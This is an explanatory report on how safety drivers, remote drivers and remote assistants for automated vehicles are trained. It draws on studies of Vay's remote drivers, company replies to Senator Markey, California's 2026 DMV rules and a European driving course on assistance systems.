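A driver in a car can feel how hard it is braking, but a remote driver has to read this from a screen. For *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving*, Hans and Adamy (2025) surveyed 19 remote drivers at Vay, which runs a remotely driven car-sharing service in Las Vegas. Eleven found braking challenging, mainly because they could not feel the car slow down and had trouble judging distance and speed. Vay gives its drivers a real steering wheel and pedals, three screens, and headphones that carry traffic noise from microphones on the car. The screens show how sharply the car is speeding up or slowing down, to replace some of the missing sensation.

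A remote operator can see only what the cameras cover, and an unnatural camera angle can distort size and distance. Designers can add information to the screen, but the operator then has to find the right item in time. In *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, Wolf and Diermeyer (2025) sorted the contents of more than 60 displays into 57 kinds of information and asked nine experts which kinds an operator needs at each stage of a call.

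The link also delays both the picture sent to the operator and the commands she sends back. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the robotaxi developer Motional reported average delays of 300 milliseconds from car to operator and 80 milliseconds back. A car at 45 mph travels 7.6 metres in the combined 380 milliseconds. Motional's operators only give advice, but if the slower driver in the earlier example of an undetected stationary vehicle were driving remotely over the same link, that driver would have to begin reacting when the vehicle was 4.3 seconds away instead of 3.9. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and says that nobody has established a comparable limit for remote assistance.

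The operator may also not know what happened before the call. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that its robotaxi operators do not continuously watch any car. They respond to requests from the automation, so an operator might see a stopped car and an empty road without having seen the child who ran behind a parked van a moment earlier. Lu's participants needed 7 to 12 seconds to take in the traffic around them, so an operator who answers sooner may still be working out where everything is. The 36 people who tested Wolf and Diermeyer's display watched the car drive itself before it requested help, which gave them context that Waymo's operators do not have.

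### How Vay trains remote drivers

*Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (Hans, Walter and Adamy, 2025) describes Vay's two-part training course, which Hans developed with colleagues. Trainees are already licensed, experienced drivers. In the system-specific part, they attend theory classes and practise the same topics on a private site. They get used to the delay, rehearse special manoeuvres, and learn how the car puts itself into a safer state if the connection fails. Once they can control the car well enough, they move to public roads. Throughout the course, a safety driver sits in the vehicle and can override the trainee with the pedals or steering wheel.

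In the area-specific part, trainees learn the roads where they will work, including busy stretches, complex junctions and places with weak mobile coverage. During the studies, Vay operated only in daylight, without rain, and on roads with speed limits of up to 35 mph.

Vay assesses trainees before the course and gives everyone a standard amount of training. Hans and colleagues propose using driving data to decide when a trainee no longer needs the safety driver. They suggest measures such as distance covered per minute and the frequency and force of harsh braking, acceleration and steering, but do not give a pass mark.

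These measures assess smooth driving rather than readiness for an emergency. The researchers count braking above 2.5 metres per second squared as harsh, but the emergency stops in the earlier example needed 7. A company that only counted harsh braking would penalise a trainee for stopping in time for a child. The company would have to check why the trainee braked, as Hans and Adamy did when they sorted such events by cause.

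### Which problems faded with practice?

Hans and Adamy analysed 183 occasions between August 2023 and December 2024 when a safety driver had to correct a trainee's mistake. The 25 trainees covered 14,292 kilometres, so this happened about once every 78 kilometres. The trainees braked too late for signs, failed to stop for lights that were turning red, reacted late to other road users or obstacles, and drifted out of their lane.

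Most of these mistakes were fairly mild. In 104 cases, the car had forced or would have forced others to react, though not with an emergency manoeuvre, or it would have broken a minor traffic rule. Only two cases carried a significant chance of damage to the car.

Interventions fell steeply over the first 400 kilometres and levelled off between about 400 and 500 kilometres. At the trainees' average speeds, 500 kilometres took roughly 24 hours of driving. Trainees with less than 200 kilometres of experience differed significantly from those with more, but the 200–500 and 500–800 kilometre groups did not differ significantly.

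Some of this improvement may not reflect skill. If weaker trainees left early, the average would improve even if nobody who stayed got better. The safety driver also decided when to intervene, and might have waited longer with a trainee who had done well for weeks.

Harsh braking also became less common with experience. Harsh acceleration did not, but the most extreme cases became milder. Hans and Adamy suggest that experienced drivers accelerated hard more often because they were more confident in their control. In the survey, one driver described adapting their braking by releasing the accelerator a few metres before braking seemed necessary, and another by lining up a box on the screen with the stop line.

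The remote drivers therefore seem to have learned to handle the car in everyday driving fairly quickly. We can infer little from this about supervising automation, because they were driving the whole time and did not have to notice that an automated system had failed. We can also infer little about emergencies, because the trainees had so few serious incidents. Hans works for Vay, which supported both studies, and the results come from one system in one city.

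### Does it help to learn the area?

Hans and colleagues tried to measure the value of area-specific training by comparing 13 remote drivers who had it with 10 who did not. The trained drivers steered sharply to the left once every 110 kilometres, while the others did so once every 19 kilometres. The trained drivers' acceleration also varied less. The force of harsh braking was about the same in both groups.

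But the two groups drove in different places. The trained group covered about 1,833 kilometres on only 9 kilometres of streets, enough to drive the whole length about 200 times. The other group covered 1,670 kilometres in an area with 1,767 kilometres of streets, so they repeated far less of it. The trained group might have driven more smoothly even without the lessons. Hans and colleagues acknowledge that differences in traffic and road design could have skewed the comparison.

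Hans and colleagues also compared two ways of teaching drivers an area. One group studied its road sections in detail, including worst cases, while the other practised typical scenarios. The detailed group braked harshly less often, and less hard when it did. However, drivers with more than 500 kilometres of experience did 77 percent of the detailed group's driving and 9 percent of the scenario group's, so the comparison cannot show whether the lessons or the extra experience made the difference. Hans and colleagues recommend scenario training in general and detailed training for difficult places such as the Las Vegas Strip, which may still be sensible.

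### What companies told a US senator in 2026

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven American developers of automated vehicles about their remote operators. The trucking company Aurora replied that its operators give advice and cannot drive the trucks (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). The table summarises six of the companies' replies.

| Company | Where operators work | Training described | Can operators move the vehicle directly? |
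|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Coursework, shadowing, assisted practice, skill assessments | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | Multi-day course, simulations, tests, then supervised work with real vehicles | No |
| Motional | Nevada | About 60 days of classroom, closed-course and supervised work | No |
| Nuro | United States | A structured qualification programme, without details | No |
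| Tesla | Texas, California | Classroom and in-car training, simulated cases, evaluations by a team lead | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | Certification for particular types of request | Only to clear a lane on a fast road, at 2 mph |

According to Tesla's letter, an operator can start direct control only when the car is stationary or moving at no more than 2 mph. Direct control lets the operator move a car out of a dangerous position without waiting for someone to reach it. The low speed limit also makes delay less dangerous, since a car at 10 mph travels 1.7 metres in 380 milliseconds, less than a quarter of the distance it would travel at 45 mph. When Waymo wrote its letter, it had not used its 2 mph tool outside training.

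Waymo said it had about 70 operators on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. About half were in the Philippines. Waymo's chief safety officer had already told a Senate hearing that some operators worked there, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Senator Markey's office said the overseas operators need a local driving licence but not an American one.

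Waymo also has an Event Response Team for its most complex cases, made up of senior operators with specialised training and based entirely in the United States. They respond to collisions, speak to passengers and police, collect data for regulators and arrange towing.

All seven companies withheld how often their operators help. May Mobility called that figure confidential, along with its internal policies and any incidents to which remote assistance had contributed. Tesla also withheld its incidents, policies and communication delays, citing trade secrets. Aurora answered the question about incidents by repeating that its operators only give advice. Motional said that remote assistance had not contributed to any crash or near miss.

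Without the missing figures, we can't tell how much practice operators get or how rushed they are, and both matter for training. Waymo provides about 400,000 trips a week, or about 34 trips per hour for each operator on duty. If cars requested help once per trip, each operator would receive a request about every two minutes and might need relief from the workload. If they requested help once in 100 trips, each operator would wait about three hours between requests and might need refresher training.

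The letters describe courses but give no results showing how often trained operators make mistakes. The companies also had good reason to stress how little their cars depend on people. Markey had the opposite incentive, since he was preparing legislation on remote operators when his office announced the findings (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

### A wrong answer about a school bus

Companies say their automation will reject dangerous advice. Waymo's letter describes a car that delayed taking a suggested path because it had detected a cyclist who would soon be in the way. The car took the path once it was clear.

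In another case, the automation did not stop a remote operator's mistake. According to Markey's office, an NTSB investigation found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from the operator. The bus was loading students, according to the NTSB's page on the case, dated March 2026.

The difference may lie in what the automation could check. A car can compare a suggested path with its own detection of a cyclist. But if it requests help because it cannot determine whether a stop sign is out, it has no better information with which to correct a wrong answer, so the safeguard is weakest on the question the operator has to answer.

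The operator's error does not by itself show a training failure. Markey's office asks whether the operator had an American licence and whether the picture was out of date, but leaves both questions open. Several explanations are possible, and they call for different remedies:

- **Training:** the operator saw the sign but did not know the rule, or had not learned to look for it.
- **Interface:** the sign was too small or hidden on the screen, or the question was unclear.
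- **Staffing:** too many requests were waiting, so the operator hurried.
- **Procedure:** the company let one person clear the car to pass a school bus when a second should have checked.

An ordinary delay seems an unlikely cause. Waymo reports median one-way delays of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. A delay that short would mislead the operator only if the sign had come out within that fraction of a second, but a longer interruption could have misled the operator.

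Investigators could narrow down the causes by showing other trained operators the same recording and asking them the same question. If most of them also answered wrongly, the course or the interface would be a more likely cause than one person's lapse. If they answered correctly only when given more time than the job normally allows, investigators should look at staffing. The operator's training and certification records would show whether the company had prepared her for school buses at all.

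### Training for what happens after the car stops

A remote operator who gives advice can rarely prevent a crash that is seconds away. The car first has to detect a problem and send a request. An operator then has to open the request, understand the scene and answer, and the car has to act on the answer. Waymo says this takes "a matter of seconds" on average and that it does not design these requests for real-time collision avoidance.

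A remote assistant is even less able to catch silent failures, because the car does not request help and she is not watching it. Remote assistance therefore cannot replace a safety driver for the failures that safety drivers find hardest to catch. A remote driver who is already in control can brake, but with added delay and without the feel of the car.

Courses in remote assistance should therefore spend less time on fast reactions and more on judgement once the car has stopped or requested help. Motional says that its operators usually deal with cars that are stationary or moving very slowly. These operators can often take another ten seconds to check a second camera, and the main danger is that they act without doing so.

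A remote supervisor may simply approve what the automation proposes. Operators at May Mobility and Motional can approve a plan suggested by the vehicle, which risks the automation bias that Parasuraman and Manzey described. Motional also evaluates operators partly by how quickly they connect and resolve a request. Speed is useful when a stopped car is blocking traffic, but an operator may learn that approving the vehicle's plan is the quickest way to finish.

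Staged failures may work better for remote operators than for drivers. Like the participants in the experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, a remote operator often has information she can check before she accepts the automation's advice. A trainer could give her sound and unsound plans for scenes such as a clear lane, a stop sign partly hidden by a tree, and a crash where one camera no longer works. In some cases the right answer would be that she cannot tell and the car should stay where it is. The trainer would record wrong approvals as well as response times.

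May Mobility's letter describes a similar practice. When reviewers find a call that an operator could have handled better, the company discusses it with the operator and turns it into a simulation for continued training. The letter gives no evidence that this reduces errors, but the simulations let other operators practise on a colleague's mistake.

After a collision, the car's cameras may not show the operator someone lying underneath or close beside it, and moving it even at 2 mph could injure that person. Training should teach the operator to keep the car still until someone at the scene has checked around it, or until she has other good evidence that moving it is safer. The company also has to give her the authority to refuse when a passenger or waiting drivers want the car moved.

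## What training do standards and regulators require?

The companies that answered Senator Markey designed their own courses for remote operators. California now regulates such courses as well as those for safety drivers, but it lets companies choose most of the content and decide who is ready to work.

### Voluntary guides and national rules

Much of the published advice on training supervisors is voluntary. SAE International's 2020 guidance on road testing, J3018, covers test drivers inside the vehicle. In 2019, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group linked to SAE, published a best practice on selecting, training and overseeing these drivers.

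BSI, the British standards body, has a guide for each kind of professional supervisor. PAS 1884, from 2021, is for organisations that run trials with safety drivers, which it calls safety operators. The second version of *Human factors for remote operations of vehicles* (BSI Flex 1887), from January 2025, covers how to select, train and assess remote operators and keep them competent afterwards. It applies only to development testing and advanced trials, so a company with thousands of robotaxis in commercial service is outside its scope. Companies can follow these guides in part or ignore them, unless a regulator, client or insurer insists.

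National rules differ in what they accept as evidence that a supervisor is ready. China's 2021 rules for road tests leave training to the testing company and require safety drivers to be able to deal with an emergency. Britain's code of practice for trials, which is not law, also makes the trial organisation responsible for its drivers' competence. Germany's 2022 ordinance on driverless vehicles, as first issued, required remote supervisors to have an engineering or technician's qualification as well as training from the manufacturer.

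The German approach would help with one problem the Chinese safety drivers described, that few of them understood the software. It suits a supervisor who deals with cars that have already stopped or sent a request for help. It would do less for a safety driver, because an engineering degree does not help anyone notice sooner that the car has failed to detect a pedestrian.

### California's rules in 2026

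California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new autonomous vehicle rules on 28 April 2026. Its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says that some provisions took effect at once and others were to follow over the next few months.

The rules also allowed heavy automated trucks in the state, and the Teamsters, a labour union, sued the DMV over permits for driverless ones (CBS News, *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*, 2026). In the meantime, the state has begun approving companies to test heavy trucks. Aurora and Kodiak were among the first, according to an August report (Lockridge, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*, 2026).

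The table lists what the California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* rules require companies to do for each kind of supervisor.

| | Safety drivers | Remote drivers | Remote assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum hours | None | None | None |
| Topics | The automation's capabilities and limits; defensive driving | The automation; when to escalate a problem; the remote-driving tools | The automation; when to escalate a problem; the assistance tools |
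| Practice | Instruction at the wheel from an experienced driver | Training for each type of task | Training for each type of request |
| Emergency scenarios | Practical experience of recovering from hazards | None specified | None specified |
| Test before working | None specified | Knowledge, and readiness for each type of task | Knowledge, and readiness for each type of request |
| Pass mark | None | None | None |
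| Retraining after a software update | None specified | None specified | None specified |
| Periodic retest | None specified | None specified | None specified |
| Driving history | Licence held for three years; limits on violations, crashes and drink-driving | Same as safety drivers | A valid licence |

California requires a company to test a car for 50,000 miles with safety drivers, or a heavy truck for 500,000, before it can apply to test without them. But the company could train those drivers in less than two days, as was done for the British minibus, and still meet the state's training rule.

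California's rule barely covers software updates. A company must tell the DMV which software version each test vehicle has when it applies for a permit, and must send in a new course outline within ten business days of any material change to the course. The earlier rule, the California Code of Regulations' *Autonomous Vehicle Test Driver Training Program*, had no such deadline in its March 2024 text. A company that changes its software but not its course has nothing to send. The most relevant line requires instruction to match a driver's experience to the "technical maturity" of the system. A cautious company might take this to mean that only its most experienced drivers should supervise new software.

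The state keeps checking drivers' records after they start work. Companies must enrol safety drivers and remote drivers in a scheme that notifies them when a driver's record changes, and must remove anyone who no longer qualifies. These checks would reveal a drink-driving conviction, but not that a driver had gradually stopped watching the road.

After the Tempe crash, the NTSB (2019) focused on that second problem. It asked Arizona to require companies to submit a plan for managing inattentive operators before testing, and to have experts review the plan. It also asked the federal road safety agency to check that companies were monitoring their operators adequately. None of these recommendations covered what operators should be taught. California requires safety drivers to stay aware of the road or actively monitor the vehicle, but the sections of its regulations on safety drivers do not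 require a camera or a second person to check that they do.

### Attendance and performance

A company must certify to the California DMV that each safety driver completed its training course, and give the date. It must also certify that the driver is competent, but the rules do not specify how to assess competence. The training rule does not require a test, though many companies give one, as Uber did.

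The requirements for remote operators are closer to proof of performance. A company may certify operators for a type of task only after assessing them, and must keep a list of the tasks each one is certified for. An operator certified only to guide cars round a blocked lane is not allowed to answer a question about a school bus. But if the company puts all "stopped vehicle ahead" requests in one category, an operator could qualify on delivery vans and then be asked about a school bus.

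California requires an assessment for remote assistants, who usually have time to check a second camera, but not for safety drivers, who may have two seconds to brake. This is probably because the course requirement for safety drivers was already in the 2024 rules, while the standards for remote staff are new. Extending the newer approach to safety drivers would be easy.

Even for remote operators, the company writes the test, sets the pass mark and marks the answers. Before a company can test without a driver on board, it must give the DMV a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. The safety case must describe how the company trains remote staff. The DMV may ask outside experts to review it, but they would be judging a written description of the training. The rules do not require anyone from outside the company to watch an operator work.

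### What an assessor could conclude about an unexpected failure

California's training rule for safety drivers includes "practical experience in recovering from hazardous driving scenarios". A company's course outline might list an emergency stop, a swerve round a foam block and a skid, and its records might show that a driver finished the course on 3 March.

An assessor who trusts the records could conclude that the driver has dealt with these three hazards at least once, but could not tell how well or whether the automation was on. The requirement comes under defensive driving, and a trainee can do all three exercises in an ordinary car, so the driver may never have had to notice that an automated car was about to hit something.

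Suppose the company adds a track test in which the automation silently fails to brake ten times, and the driver stops in time every time. This is much better evidence, but ten successes are still few. The calculation used earlier for the roundabout, here 1 − 0.05<sup>1/10</sup>, shows that the driver could still miss up to 26 percent of such failures. A driver who misses one in five would pass the test about 11 percent of the time.

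To bring that upper bound down to 5 percent, the driver would have to catch 59 failures without a miss. By the tenth, she would be expecting the next one, so the test would measure how she brakes when she anticipates a failure. The company could hide the failures among uneventful runs, but at one failure in every 20, the test would take 1,180 runs.

An assessor therefore can't be very confident that a particular driver will catch an unexpected failure, but she can find out more about the course. The company could surprise each of 59 recruits once, with the same failure, and count how many brake in time. If all of them did, the assessor could be 95 percent confident that no more than about 5 percent of people who take the course would miss that failure soon afterwards. This only works if the early recruits don't tell the later ones what is coming, and it gives no assurance about a different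 failure or about the same drivers a year later.

### What private owners are offered

California's testing rules apply to vehicles designed for Levels 3 to 5, so they don't cover the owner of a Level 2 car, who has to watch the road as closely as a safety driver does. That owner's only preparation is an ordinary driving licence, the manual and whatever the dealer says.

For *Exploring ADAS driver training in driving academies*, Kim, Calvert and Hagenzieker (2026) interviewed 14 instructors who had taught owners about assistance systems in Spain, Slovenia, Germany and Belgium. All had taught the Hi-Drive course in 2024 and 2025, to 165 licensed drivers in total. The three-and-a-half-hour course had 30 minutes of theory, 75 minutes on a track, 90 minutes on public roads and a short debrief. Two or three trainees usually shared a car. If three split the road time equally, each drove for about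 half an hour.

The instructors thought buyers learn little from dealers. One in Slovenia said nobody there explains a new car's functions to its buyer. Some trainees had switched features off because they did not understand them. Others trusted the features too much, including one who thought lane assistance and adaptive cruise control would let him use social media in heavy traffic.

All 14 instructors thought the course worked. They said it made nervous drivers more willing to use the systems and taught overconfident drivers the systems' limits. But Kim and colleagues did not measure how anyone drove afterwards. The two effects could also conflict. One instructor described how satisfied trainees were after feeling the car brake hard at the last second. A frightened driver may need that experience, but the man on social media may take it as further proof that the car will keep him safe.

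The instructors' main practical difficulty was that cars differ. Systems with similar names work at different speeds and have their controls in different places, and one instructor said that Audi drivers were "completely lost" in a BMW. Some suggested teaching older drivers one to one in their own cars. This would also help the training carry over to everyday driving, because drivers would practise with the controls they normally use. However, another instructor said that individual training was too expensive to sell directly to drivers.

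The instructors recommended that new drivers wait to take the course until they could drive well without assistance, typically about six months after they started driving. None of the instructors had taught the course to new drivers, so this was professional judgement. Kim and colleagues suggest including a little theory in the first licence course to correct common misconceptions, and adding a practical module some months later.

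### Should training be compulsory for owners?

Mukherjee, Parekh and Tayal (2025), in *Certified to Drive*, propose that American states require drivers of Level 2 cars to take a course and earn a certificate. The course would be modeled on the federal rules for new commercial drivers and would combine theory with practice in a car. Drivers would have to recertify every few years or after a significant update, and could not insure such a car without a certificate. As a milder option, states could publish short official videos and documents with quizzes, and add the material to existing driving courses.

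The best argument for making training compulsory is that voluntary courses miss many of the drivers who need them. Kim and colleagues note that many of their instructors' trainees already had an interest in the technology or experience with it. Owners who have never wondered whether their car can detect a stopped lorry are unlikely to sign up. Cyclists and pedestrians share the risk but have no say in whether these owners get trained. States already require driving tests for much the same reason.

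Cost is a serious objection, and it grows with every update that requires retraining. About 160,000 people had Tesla's FSD Beta in September 2022. Giving them all the Hi-Drive course once, with three trainees to an instructor, would take about 187,000 hours of teaching, or a year's work for about 125 instructors at 1,500 hours each. A large carmaker could afford that. But if a significant update came out every three months and everyone had to retrain each time, it would take about 500 instructors, whose own knowledge of the car would also keep going out of date. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge cost and rapid change as problems, and add that rural drivers might struggle to reach a course, some drivers would resent it, and states would find it hard to enforce.

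They say less about whether certificates would prevent crashes. They say that trained operators in fields such as flying and trucking have fewer incidents, but give no figures. Those operators also train for far longer than any car owner would. The crash evidence from skid and hazard courses for ordinary drivers is mixed at best. Short courses can correct particular mistakes, such as switching automation on in glare, but nobody has shown that a compulsory course for owners of Level 2 cars saves lives. A state could test this by introducing one in randomly chosen counties first.

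The hardest question is who would be responsible after a crash. Mukherjee and colleagues want training partly because they think drivers get too much of the blame when automation fails, but certificates could shift more blame onto drivers. A carmaker facing a lawsuit could use the driver's certificate as evidence that she knew the system's limits, and she might well have known them. The 12 drivers who crashed in a sharp curve in the second AAA experiment had also learned the relevant limit. A certificate would have accurately recorded their knowledge without predicting whether they would brake in time.

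Mukherjee and colleagues compare owners with the pilots in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, who had not been properly trained for the way the aircraft's automation could behave. But they accept that design faults contributed to those crashes, and better training would not have removed those faults. A law on owner training could therefore state that a training certificate does not reduce the maker's liability for foreseeable failures, including drivers' foreseeable failure to notice in time.
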